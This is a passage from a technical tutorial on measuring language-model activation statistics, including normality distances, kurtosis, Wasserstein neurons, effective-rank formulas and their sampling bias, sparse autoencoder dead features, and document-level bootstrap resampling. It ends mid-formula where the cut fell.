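With enough data, a test for an exact shape will reject the data over departures too small to matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of a Gaussian. At the 5% level, it rejects the Gaussian if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 for 100 values and 0.0004 for 10 million. Rounding perfectly Gaussian activations with a standard deviation of 1 to bfloat16 creates gaps of about 0.001, so 10 million of them would fail the test.

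A p-value from a normality test on millions of tokens is almost useless for describing the shape of a neuron's activation distribution, so it is better to report how far the distribution is from normal. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) treats a distribution as practically normal if, after standardising, its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the normal distribution is at most 0.1.

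Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, use a different measure. They standardise a neuron's activations, pair each one with the Gaussian value of the same rank, and average the absolute differences. In symbols, the Wasserstein distance is

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q)| dq,

where F⁻¹(q) is the neuron's quantile at q and Φ⁻¹(q) is the standard Gaussian's. A distance of 0.3 means that the values would have to move by an average of 0.3 standard deviations to become Gaussian.

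Both measures also depend on how often the two-state neuron is on.

| Share of tokens in the on state | Kurtosis | Largest gap | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 2% | 25.7 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 30.2 | 0.097 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 12.7 | 0.013 | 0.04 |

A neuron that is on for 1% of tokens would count as practically normal under the 10% rule, despite a kurtosis of 30. The rule describes the bulk of the values and almost entirely misses rare events, which are often what interpretability researchers are looking for. Kurtosis has the opposite weakness, since two balanced peaks give a low value. Reporting both a distance and the kurtosis covers more cases than either alone.

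### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues used skewness and kurtosis to describe universal neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with its best matches in four other training runs was more than 0.5 higher than with randomly rotated layers, though they noted that this cutoff is arbitrary. By this definition, they reported that 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

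They then computed the mean, skewness and kurtosis of each neuron's values before the nonlinearity. Most neurons looked Gaussian, with a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3. Universal neurons typically had a large negative bias and a negative mean, with very high skewness and kurtosis compared with other neurons in the same layer. Their values were usually negative and occasionally very positive, much like those of the two-state neuron. The comparison uses percentiles within each layer, so it shows how universal neurons rank more clearly than how large their skewness or kurtosis is.

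Gurnee and colleagues point out that this is the shape we would expect from a monosemantic neuron, which responds to a single property of the text. Many of the universal neurons they inspected had simple descriptions. For example, they found neurons that respond to a single letter for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet. But a neuron that fires strongly on three unrelated rare words could have the same skewness and kurtosis, so the evidence that a neuron is monosemantic comes from inspecting what it responds to.

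Part of the association may also come from how the neurons were selected. A rotated layer consists of random mixtures of neurons, which can track a neuron that shares much of its variation with many others but will hardly track one that fires alone on rare tokens. Subtracting the rotated result would then favor heavy-tailed neurons. This doesn't account for the correlations between models, but it makes the group's high kurtosis less surprising.

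### Gaussian distributions within a topic

Haider and colleagues recorded hidden-state coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B on five labelled datasets and computed the statistics of their distributions separately for each class of text, such as sports news. They call these coordinates "neurons", but they are different from the feed-forward neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied. The table gives each statistic averaged across all coordinates.

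| Dataset | Kurtosis | Share practically normal |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (short messages) | 3.16 | 99.9% |
| AG News (news topics) | 3.41 | 99.95% |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 3.59 | 99.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.93 | 99.95% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 3.99 | 91.3% |

The average skewness was within 0.01 of zero on every dataset. Haider and colleagues conclude that activations within a class are approximately normal and that the means differ between classes. For the coordinates most active on a class, the distributions for different classes often had little overlap. In GPT-2, this separation began around layers 5 and 6 and grew in later layers.

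The evidence for a roughly Gaussian bulk seems good, but the evidence about the tails is weaker. A Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 4, and it produces values beyond four standard deviations nearly 20 times as often as a Gaussian. Averaging the skewness also hides departures in opposite directions, since the average would be zero if half the coordinates had a skewness of 2 and the other half −2. The average absolute skewness would have been more informative.

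Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, report that activations within each class are roughly Gaussian, both in Gemma-2-2B and in the features of sparse autoencoders trained on it. The two papers share three authors, so this is not an independent replication. To measure how far a neuron separates k classes, Fereidouni and colleagues take the entropy of an equal mixture of its activation distributions for the k classes and subtract the average entropy of the individual distributions. They then take the square root and rescale it so that 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. On AG News, the average score was 0.366 for the model's own coordinates, 0.650 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.709 for one with about 65,000.

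Some of that increase may come from a scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a 1 to any neuron whose activations all belong to a single class, so a feature that fires on only two texts, both about sports, gets a perfect score. Sparse features are much more likely to meet this condition than coordinates that are active on every text, so it would help to repeat the comparison using only features that fire at least a minimum number of times.

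### Neurons far from Gaussian

Sawmya and colleagues looked for neurons with unusually shaped output distributions in Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They recorded the outputs of every linear layer in the feed-forward blocks, before any nonlinearity. Most outputs were reasonably Gaussian, but every feed-forward block had a small group of strongly non-Gaussian neurons, which they called Wasserstein neurons. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron had a Wasserstein distance of 0.050 from a Gaussian, compared with 0.524 for a neuron with an irregular distribution. In Pythia-1.4B, Wasserstein neurons appeared within the first 10 to 20 billion tokens of training.

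The two-state neuron's Wasserstein distance of 0.37 would be closer to that of the irregular example. If the neuron were on for only 0.1% of tokens, its distance would be 0.04, lower than the random neuron's, and a search for high Wasserstein distances would miss it.

Sawmya and colleagues think Wasserstein neurons give different outputs for similar inputs. They support this with a measure called mapping difficulty. For each pair of tokens, they divide the difference between the neuron's two outputs by the median output difference, and divide the distance between the two input vectors by the maximum input distance. Mapping difficulty is the first result divided by the second, averaged over all pairs. It correlates strongly with Wasserstein distance across neurons.

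At least part of this correlation seems built into the formula. If all inputs were equally far apart, mapping difficulty would be the mean output difference divided by the median, which depends only on the shape of the output distribution. This ratio is 1.18 for a Gaussian and 1.48 for the two-state neuron. A neuron could get a higher mapping difficulty from the shape of its output distribution alone, without separating unusually similar inputs. The group's examples of similar inputs with very different outputs are better evidence for the claim.

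In a follow-up paper, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) checked whether kurtosis would have picked out the same neurons. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked neurons by several measures of the gate before SiLU and compared the top 1% of each ranking. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. I've converted it here to the share of one list that also appears on the other.

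| Rankings compared with Wasserstein distance | Overlap across layers |
|---|---|
| Mapping difficulty | 80% to 91% |
| Size of the skewness | 39% to 69% |
| Size of the excess kurtosis | 15% to 44% |

Kurtosis and Wasserstein distance select different neurons. The likely reason, illustrated by the two-state table, is that a neuron with balanced peaks has a large distance and a low kurtosis, while one with rare extreme values can have a small distance and a high kurtosis. A claim that "non-Gaussian neurons" matter is therefore incomplete without the measure used to find them. Both groups also found that intervening on Wasserstein neurons damaged the model disproportionately. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), which uses the idea to decide which weights to prune, reports that these neurons are concentrated in the up and gate projections.

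### Where two peaks come from

Two clear peaks in a neuron's histogram can mean that the neuron detects a property that each token either has or lacks. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron like this, which activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A mixed corpus or token position can also produce two peaks.

They also found a neuron that is active in medical text, such as PubMed abstracts, and inactive elsewhere. On a corpus that combines abstracts with web pages, its second peak would reflect the share of medical text. The number of peaks can also change with the mixture. For example, a coordinate might follow a Gaussian within each of two topics, with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3 apart. Its histogram has two peaks if the topics have equal shares of the corpus, but only one if a topic makes up just 5%, because that topic's peak disappears into the tail of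 the other. The model and both topics are the same in each case. The results of Haider and colleagues suggest that such mixtures could be common.

Token position can have the same effect. If a neuron's activation is high on the first 50 tokens of each context and low afterwards, the upper peak contains 10% of the values with 512-token contexts and 2.4% with 2,048-token contexts. A massive activation on the first token is the extreme case. The coordinate with one value of 2,500 among its 2,048 values has a bimodality coefficient of almost exactly 1, the maximum.

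The simplest check is to draw separate histograms for each source and each range of positions. If both peaks remain within a single source and a narrow range of positions, neither explanation is enough, and the next step is to read the tokens in each peak. Gurnee and colleagues also measure how much of a neuron's variance a yes-or-no label explains:

1 − [(1 − β)σ₀² + βσ₁²]/σ²,

where β is the share of tokens with the label, σ₁² is the variance on those tokens, σ₀² is the variance on the others and σ² is the total variance. A label that matched the two-state neuron's on state perfectly would score 1 − 0.265/0.755 = 0.65. The remaining third is variation within the states, so a score well below 1 doesn't mean that the label is wrong. Comparing the scores of labels for source, position and token type shows which of them fits best. As with French text and its accents, it can't separate labels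 that nearly always occur together.

Some neurons' activations have more than two peaks. Kong and colleagues describe neuron 5176 in the second feed-forward block of Pythia-1.4B, which has several peaks among its negative values. They took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten whose outputs differed most relative to their inputs. Most involved function words, such as "for" paired with "the", and in eight of the ten pairs the neuron's value was negative for both tokens. A firing fraction with a threshold of zero would count the neuron as inactive on both tokens in those pairs and would not capture the difference. This example is a single neuron, but the group found similar patterns in the same layer, such as a neuron that separates punctuation from other tokens.

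### Kurtosis across coordinates

The statistics so far each describe one component over many tokens. Elhage and colleagues instead computed the kurtosis across the residual stream's coordinates on each token to detect a privileged basis.

The argument for using a kurtosis of 3 as the baseline is that if the axes are arbitrary, each feature should point in a random direction. Drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the resulting vector gives such a direction. An activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the activation vector's coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3.

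A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence for a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out. Elhage and colleagues note that the features themselves might have Gaussian values, so the coordinates could look Gaussian even if each represented a single feature. They consider this unlikely when features are sparse.

They used kurtosis to narrow down the cause of the heavy tails in their model. Standard layer normalisation treats the axes slightly differently from other directions, so they trained a model with a version that treats all directions the same. The tails were still about as heavy, or heavier. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. These models performed about as well as the original, and the kurtosis in the residual stream was almost exactly 3.

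When every layer shared the same rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates inside the layers. When each layer had its own rotation, only slight tails remained, mostly in early layers. Large values apparently build up on a few axes only if the layers share the same set of axes. The team took the return of the tails inside the layers as strong evidence that limited numerical precision was not the cause. Training with mismatched axes also did no harm, which they took as moderate evidence against that cause. They therefore mainly suspected the Adam optimiser.

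Massive activations can also distort the average kurtosis over tokens. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a token with one enormous value has a kurtosis of about 1,278. If this happened only on the first token of each 1,024-token sequence, and every other token had a kurtosis of 3, the average would be 4.2. Reporting the median alongside the mean would show whether heavy tails occur throughout the text or only at the start.

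## Effective rank of the covariance

Statistics for single coordinates leave out how the coordinates vary together. Two neurons that always rise and fall in proportion have two histograms, but their joint activations lie along a single line. Effective rank reflects this because it is computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

### From a table to eigenvalues

To compute the covariance matrix for the small table of four invented neurons and six tokens, we first subtract each column's mean (0.2, 0, 9 and 0), which turns the row for "Lisbon" into (2.7, −0.1, 0.2, −0.4). Then, for each pair of columns, we multiply the centred values token by token and average the six products to get that pair's entry in the matrix.

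| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.467 | −0.075 | 0.102 | −0.205 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.075 | 0.117 | 0.015 | −0.020 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.017 | −0.038 |
| Neuron 4 | −0.205 | −0.020 | −0.038 | 0.107 |

The diagonal holds the variances of the four neurons. The third step is to compute the eigenvalues, which any numerical library can do. They are 1.508, 0.137, 0.061 and 0.001, and they add up to the sum of the variances, 1.707. Each is the variance along one of four perpendicular directions. The first direction is almost the same as neuron 1's axis and accounts for 88% of the total variance. The last eigenvalue is close to zero because one weighted combination of the neurons barely changes across the six tokens.

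For a real layer, dividing the matrix M from the one-pass algorithm by the number of tokens n gives the covariance matrix. Some papers instead use the singular values of the centred table. The k-th singular value is √(nλₖ), where λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, so the eigenvalues and singular values can be computed from each other.

### Four ways to count directions

Let pₖ = λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ be the share of the total variance along direction k, and let qₖ = √λₖ / Σⱼ √λⱼ be the k-th singular value's share of the sum of all singular values. Researchers turn these shares into a count in at least four ways.

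- Effective rank, as Roy and Vetterli defined it in 2007, is exp(−Σ qₖ log qₖ), the exponential of the entropy of the singular-value shares.
- A variant applies the same formula to the variance shares, exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).
- The participation ratio is (Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ², which equals 1/Σpₖ².
- The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is Σλₖ/λ₁, or 1/p₁. (The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues.) Some papers call this the stable rank.

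If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, all four formulas give D. On other spectra they can give very different values. The last column of the table below is for a component with 100 coordinates, one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1.

| Measure | Four-neuron table | One eigenvalue of 100, 99 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of singular values | 2.5 | 88 |
| Entropy of eigenvalues | 1.5 | 20 |
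| Participation ratio | 1.27 | 3.9 |
| Trace over largest eigenvalue | 1.13 | 2.0 |

The singular values of the second spectrum are one 10 and ninety-nine 1s, for a total of 109. The largest is only 9% of that total, so the entropy is close to that of 100 equal values. The largest eigenvalue, however, is 100/199 of the eigenvalue total, or about half. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalue shares, which reduces the weight of the small ones further, and comes to 199²/10,099 ≈ 3.9.

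The order in the table holds for every spectrum, so the entropy of singular values never gives the lowest count and the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue never gives the highest. Using different formulas, two papers could correctly describe the same activations while one reports that the layer uses 88% of its dimensions and the other reports 4%. We can't convert one figure into another without the eigenvalues, so a report should name the formula and, if possible, publish the spectrum.

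Another common measure is the number of directions needed to explain 90% of the variance, which is 81 in this example. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that the r largest eigenvalues typically explain 70–80% of the variance, where r is the participation ratio. Here the four largest explain only 52%, so the rule can fail for a spectrum with one dominant direction and a long tail.

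Very different spectra can also have the same count. A participation ratio near 4 could come from four equal directions or from the spectrum above. The same ambiguity arises with categories instead of directions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 language models, labelled what each compared time to, and took the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. 85% of the responses compared time to a river and no other comparison came close, but two common comparisons could have given the same effective number.

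### Size and sparsity

None of the four measures depends on the overall scale of the activations. If we divide every activation by 1,000, the variance falls by a factor of a million, but the effective rank stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a related effect when they turned the responses into vectors with a text-embedding model. Of the 12 topics they tested, time had the least variation among responses from the same model, but the second-highest effective rank and the highest participation ratio. The responses were close together, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions. Any report of effective rank should therefore also give the total variance.

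Effective rank is also separate from sparsity. If 1,000 neurons each fire independently on 1% of tokens with the same strength, their covariance has 1,000 equal eigenvalues, so the effective rank is 1,000 and the sparsity is 99%. If all the neurons instead share one activation value that varies between tokens but is never zero, the effective rank is 1 and the sparsity is zero.

Szatkowski and colleagues compared effective rank with tolerance for zeroed activations in Gemma and Llama models, using text from the WinoGrande task. The effective rank of feed-forward activations was a smaller share of width in larger models, and these models tended to tolerate more zeroed activations. This fits the idea that larger models have more redundancy. But the gate had about the same effective rank as the product of gate and up-projection, although the product tolerates far more zeros. Szatkowski and colleagues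 conclude that effective rank alone may not be enough to predict how well a model copes with sparsification.

### Centring and large coordinates

If we don't subtract the means first, the matrix of average products equals the covariance plus μμᵀ, where μ is the vector of means. This extra term has a single direction, and its size is the squared length of μ. In the four-neuron table, it raises the largest eigenvalue to about 81, almost exactly along neuron 3, which varies least. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the extra term lowers the participation ratio from 100 to 1.2 and the effective rank from 100 to 58.

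To compute the covariance, we first subtract each coordinate's mean over tokens. Chun and colleagues point out that subtracting each input's mean across neurons instead gives a different dimensionality, which is better suited to studying how neurons vary together than how a network represents its inputs. If the matrix is centred along the wrong axis, the software will still return a plausible number without any warning.

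Centring doesn't help with a coordinate that has a very large variance. The hypothetical coordinate with a massive activation on one token in 2,048 has a variance of about 3,050. Suppose it belongs to a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, and the other 4,095 each have a variance of 0.25.

| Measure | Without the massive activation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of singular values | 4,096 | 3,717 |
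| Entropy of eigenvalues | 4,096 | 14 |
| Participation ratio | 4,096 | 1.8 |
| Trace over largest eigenvalue | 4,096 | 1.3 |

One in every 8.4 million entries in the activation table is the massive activation. A participation ratio of 1.8 reflects the difference between first tokens and all others, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the layer varies along about two directions. The entropy of singular values falls by only 9%, which is a good reason to prefer it for the residual stream. Even so, it is better to compute the covariance without first tokens, or at least to report results with and without them.

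Dropping tokens won't help with outlier features, because they are large on many tokens. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the covariance would bring all four counts in the example back to 4,096. But the result would then depend on the choice of axes, and a coordinate that hardly varies would count as much as the one that varies most. These drawbacks seem serious for the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in the computation.

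### Too few tokens

With too few tokens, the participation ratio comes out too low. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate law for the size of the error. If P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ is the true participation ratio, the ordinary estimate γ_naive satisfies

E[1/γ_naive] ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

For 1,000 inputs, 4,096 neurons and a true value of 500, the right-hand side is 0.001 + 0.00024 + 0.002, so the estimate is about 308. The law assumes that P, Q and γ are all large, that the activations are centred, and that the squared length of the vector is about the same for every input, and likewise for every neuron.

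The 1/Q term applies when the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population, as in a brain. In a language model, we can record every coordinate of a layer, so we don't need the term to estimate that layer's participation ratio. Without it, the estimate in the example is about 333.

The error comes from comparing tokens with themselves. For centred activations, the participation ratio is the square of the tokens' average squared length, divided by the average squared dot product between two randomly chosen tokens. Suppose every activation vector has length 1 and the true ratio is 500. The squared dot product between two different tokens then averages 1/500, or 0.002. But a table of 1,000 tokens has a million ordered pairs, and 1,000 of them pair a token with itself, giving a squared dot product of 1. These pairs raise the average to about 0.003, which lowers the estimate to about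 333.

The correction is to average over pairs of different tokens only. With kᵢⱼ for the dot product of tokens i and j, the corrected denominator is

(Σkᵢⱼ² − Σkᵢᵢ²) / (P(P − 1)),

where the first sum runs over all pairs and the second over single tokens. The numerator, the average of kᵢᵢkⱼⱼ, gets the same treatment.

Centring complicates this, because the mean also comes from the sampled tokens and so reintroduces the overlap. The full estimator works on uncentred activations and builds the centring into the formula. It is

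(⟨kᵢᵢkⱼⱼ⟩ − 2⟨kᵢᵢkⱼₗ⟩ + ⟨kᵢⱼkₗᵣ⟩) / (⟨kᵢⱼ²⟩ − 2⟨kᵢⱼkⱼₗ⟩ + ⟨kᵢⱼkₗᵣ⟩),

where the angle brackets are averages over tokens i, j, l and r that are all different. It therefore needs at least four tokens. The numerator and denominator are each unbiased. Their ratio isn't quite, but the remaining error is usually small. For recordings from a sample of neurons, Chun and colleagues apply the same idea to the columns. They also have a version for noisy recordings that combines two repeated trials, which a language model doesn't normally need because the same text gives essentially the same activations each time.

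On synthetic data with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimator stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the law gives an ordinary estimate of about 29. On four sets of brain recordings whose true dimensionality is unknown, the corrected estimate changed least when inputs or neurons were removed.

They also applied it to a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. Correcting only for the choice of sentences worked as well as the full correction. Correcting only for the choice of neurons worked as badly as no correction, as expected when every neuron is measured. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low in every layer, but it still showed the general pattern of rising towards the middle layers and then falling. A biased estimate can therefore still be useful for comparing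 layers measured on the same sentences, though this one hid some smaller differences.

Small samples also shrink the differences between components. The table gives the ordinary estimate that the law predicts for two layers whose coordinates were all recorded.

| Tokens | True value 500 | True value 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 97 |
| 256 | 169 | 236 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 750 |
| 10,000 | 476 | 2,308 |
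| 100,000 | 498 | 2,913 |

With 256 tokens, the estimated effective ranks of the two layers differ by a factor of 1.4, when the true factor is 6. The ordinary estimate reaches 95% of the true effective rank only when the number of tokens is 19 times that rank.

The right way to compute effective rank over many batches is to merge the batches' means and covariance matrices, then compute the eigenvalues once at the end. A common shortcut is to compute the effective rank of each batch and average the results, but this doesn't remove the error, however many batches there are. A centred batch of 256 tokens spans at most 255 directions, so neither its effective rank nor the average can exceed 255. For the first layer in the table, the average would settle at about 169, with a misleadingly small standard error.

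Too few tokens can also create a false trend with model size. Suppose the true participation ratio is half the width in two layers, one with 1,000 coordinates and one with 5,000. Estimates from 5,000 tokens would be about 45% and 33% of the width, so the wider layer would seem more redundant.

When tokens' activation vectors differ in length, the effective number of tokens falls. In the more general form of the law, P is multiplied by the square of the mean squared length, divided by the mean of the fourth power of the length. If 1% of tokens have a squared length 100 times that of the others, this factor is about 0.039, so 1,000 tokens count as about 39. Correlation between tokens of the same document should reduce the effective number further, since the law treats inputs as independent.

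The law applies only to the participation ratio. The entropy-based effective rank is also at most P − 1, but its error differs in size. A simple check for bias is to compute the effective rank on a tenth of the tokens, then on all of them, and see whether it rises. Repeating the measurement on several samples of the same size doesn't reveal the bias, because every sample shares it. The tiny spread that Wang and colleagues found across five samples therefore doesn't rule out bias, although with 10 million tokens for 4,096 coordinates the bias is probably negligible. The next section uses the bootstrap, which has a similar limitation for eigenvalues.

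### Attention outputs

Wang and colleagues applied Roy and Vetterli's formula to centred activations. Their headline figures for effective rank are about 60% of each model's width for attention outputs and about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Their results for the middle layers of several models vary more than these figures suggest.

| Model and text | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
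|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SlimPajama | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, SlimPajama | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, SlimPajama | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, SlimPajama | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

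The attention output has a lower effective rank than the feed-forward output in every row, so this difference looks reliable. The comparison with the residual stream is less consistent, since the residual stream has the lowest effective rank of the three in two of the Qwen3 rows.

Activations can have an effective rank of 60% and still vary in every direction. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, all singular values of the feed-forward output and the residual stream are larger than 1% of the largest one. For the attention output, 74.7% are. Variance scales with the square of the singular value, so about a quarter of the attention output's directions each have at most 1/10,000 of the largest variance.

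To find out how many directions the model needs, Wang and colleagues replaced an activation with its projection onto the n directions of largest variance and measured the loss on the next token. They expressed the result as

(L_zero − L_n) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_n is the loss with n directions, L_original is the normal loss and L_zero is the loss with the whole activation set to zero. A value of 0.99 means that the projection recovers 99% of what the model loses without the component.

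| Activation in Llama-3.1-8B | Share of directions that recovers 99% of the loss |
|---|---|
| Attention output | 39.1% |
| Feed-forward output | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | 96.9% |

For the attention output, about 1,600 of 4,096 directions are enough, well below the effective rank of about 2,500. The target is probably stricter for the attention output than for the residual stream. Zeroing the whole residual stream should do far more damage than zeroing one attention layer, so the remaining 1% of that damage is likely to be a much larger loss for the residual stream. Even so, the attention output needs fewer directions. Because this test intervenes on the model, it is stronger evidence than the effective rank that the attention output's low-variance directions are dispensable. Such directions may matter in other components, since variance is generally a poor guide to a direction's importance.

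Wang and colleagues attribute much of the low rank to the output matrix. The variance of the output along any direction equals the variance of the heads' stacked vector along a corresponding direction, multiplied by the square of the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks it. They found that the matrix shrinks some directions strongly, and suggest that overlap between heads explains this. For example, 32 heads that each write to 128 directions can fill all 4,096 only if no two heads share any.

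However, the size of each factor is partly arbitrary, because the value matrix can stretch each head's result vector and the output matrix can undo the stretch. This would change the effective rank of the stacked vector and the apparent role of the output matrix, but not the effective rank of the output. The 60% figure is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

### Dead autoencoder features

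The low rank of attention outputs matters in practice because sparse autoencoders trained on them tend to have many dead features. Wang and colleagues noticed that published autoencoders had more dead features in layers of Llama-3.1-8B where the activations had a lower effective rank. They then trained their own autoencoders with 32,768 features. The table shows the share of these features that are dead when the encoder keeps the 32, 64 or 128 largest feature activations on each token.

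| Activation | Effective rank | 32 kept | 64 kept | 128 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 15 attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 23 attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 15 residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23 residual stream | 3,634 | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

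Attention outputs have far more dead features than the residual stream in every column. Within each type, effective rank is a much weaker predictor of dead features. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, but with 32 features kept, 45.7% of features are dead in one and 0.26% in the other. With 128 kept, the attention output at layer 23 has more dead features than the one at layer 15, even though its effective rank is higher. Attention outputs and residual streams also differ in many ways besides rank, so the table alone is weak evidence that low rank causes dead features.

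The team's next experiment is more informative because it changes only the autoencoder's starting point. Training normally begins with feature directions chosen at random from the whole space. On average, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only 19% of its squared length within the 768 directions of largest variance, and the rest lies in directions where the activations hardly vary. Wang and colleagues projected every starting direction onto those 768 directions, set the encoder to match, and then trained as usual. They compared this with standard training and with an auxiliary loss, an existing method that adds a penalty to bring inactive features back into use. The results are averages over three training seeds for the middle layer's attention output, with 50 features kept.

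| Method | Dead features out of 32,768 | Reconstruction error | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Projected start | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

The last column shows how much the language model's loss rises when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made all three results worse than standard training, so the benefit depends on which subspace is used, not just on its size. The projected start made little difference on the residual stream, which is close to full rank.

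The extra live features seem to be as good as the others. In a blinded rating of 50 features from each kind of autoencoder, 31 from the projected start and 30 from standard training had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. The error in the low-variance directions that the starting features had avoided was also about the same, at 0.0033 and 0.0035.

At layer 7, however, the projected start left 5,308 dead features, compared with 98 for the auxiliary loss, although the projected start still had the lower reconstruction error. With a million features, it again left more dead features than the auxiliary loss. The paper also reports a fall from 87% dead features to below 1% at that size, but this was the combined effect of the projected start and a change of optimiser from Adam to SparseAdam. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradients and goes on using it while a feature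 is inactive, whereas SparseAdam updates a feature's parameters and averages only when the feature is active.

In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues call the low-rank structure a key cause of dead features, but in their discussion they say the causal mechanism is unresolved. The experiment shows that the starting directions matter for these activations, but not why features with poor starting directions stay dead. The cause could be competition between features or the way the optimiser works. The benefit largely disappeared in autoencoders that began training with many features active per token and became sparse later. Feature directions drifted out of the high-variance subspace during that early phase.

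## Checking stability with the bootstrap

If a neuron fires on 0.3% of tokens in 1,000 documents, it might fire on 0.2% or 0.5% in another 1,000 from the same corpus. The bootstrap estimates this variation without collecting more text. It draws many new samples of 1,000 documents from the original 1,000, as if they were the whole corpus, and recomputes the statistic on each. The draws are with replacement, so a document can appear several times in a new sample or not at all.

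### The procedure

1. Run the model once and keep each component's totals separately for every document: the number of tokens, the sums of the first four powers of the activation (measured from a fixed value near the mean, to limit rounding error), and the counts above each threshold.
2. Draw as many documents as the sample contains, at random and with replacement. This is one resample. On average, it leaves out about 37% of the documents.
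3. Add up the totals, counting a document twice if it appears twice, and compute the statistic from them.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there are 1,000 values.
5. Sort the values and report the 25th and the 975th as a 95% interval, along with the estimate from the original sample.

Storing five 64-bit totals per neuron and document takes about 4 gigabytes for the 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium and 1,000 documents. More resamples make the interval's endpoints less noisy, but they don't make up for having few documents.

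A label such as "two peaks" has no confidence interval, so its stability is reported as the share of resamples that get the same label as the original sample, for example 940 out of 1,000. A low share can also come from a poor labelling rule. The invented two-state neuron has a bimodality coefficient of 0.48 if it is on for 1% of tokens, which is below the cutoff of 0.56, and 0.64 if it is on for 2%, which is above it. If the on share varied between 1% and 2% across resamples, the label would change even though every histogram had two clear peaks.

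Labels that depend on a p-value are a bad choice for the bootstrap. A resample repeats some documents, which makes it lumpier than a real sample, so a test for extra peaks will find them too often. A rule based on the height of the valley between two peaks works better, such as requiring it to be less than half the height of the lower peak.

### Documents as the unit

Suppose a neuron that responds to Portuguese cities fires 200 times in 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. One travel article contains 150 of the firings, and 50 other documents contain one each. If we resample single tokens, 95% of resamples have between about 172 and 228 firings, so the firing fraction looks well measured. If we resample documents, the travel article is missing from 37% of resamples and appears at least twice in 26%. The 95% interval then runs from about 40 to 510 firings. The wider interval is the right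 one to report, because another 1,000 documents might contain no such article or three.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they sample several patients from each medical practice. They measure it with the design effect, which *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines as the variance of an estimate under clustered sampling divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of observations. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual formula,

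design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

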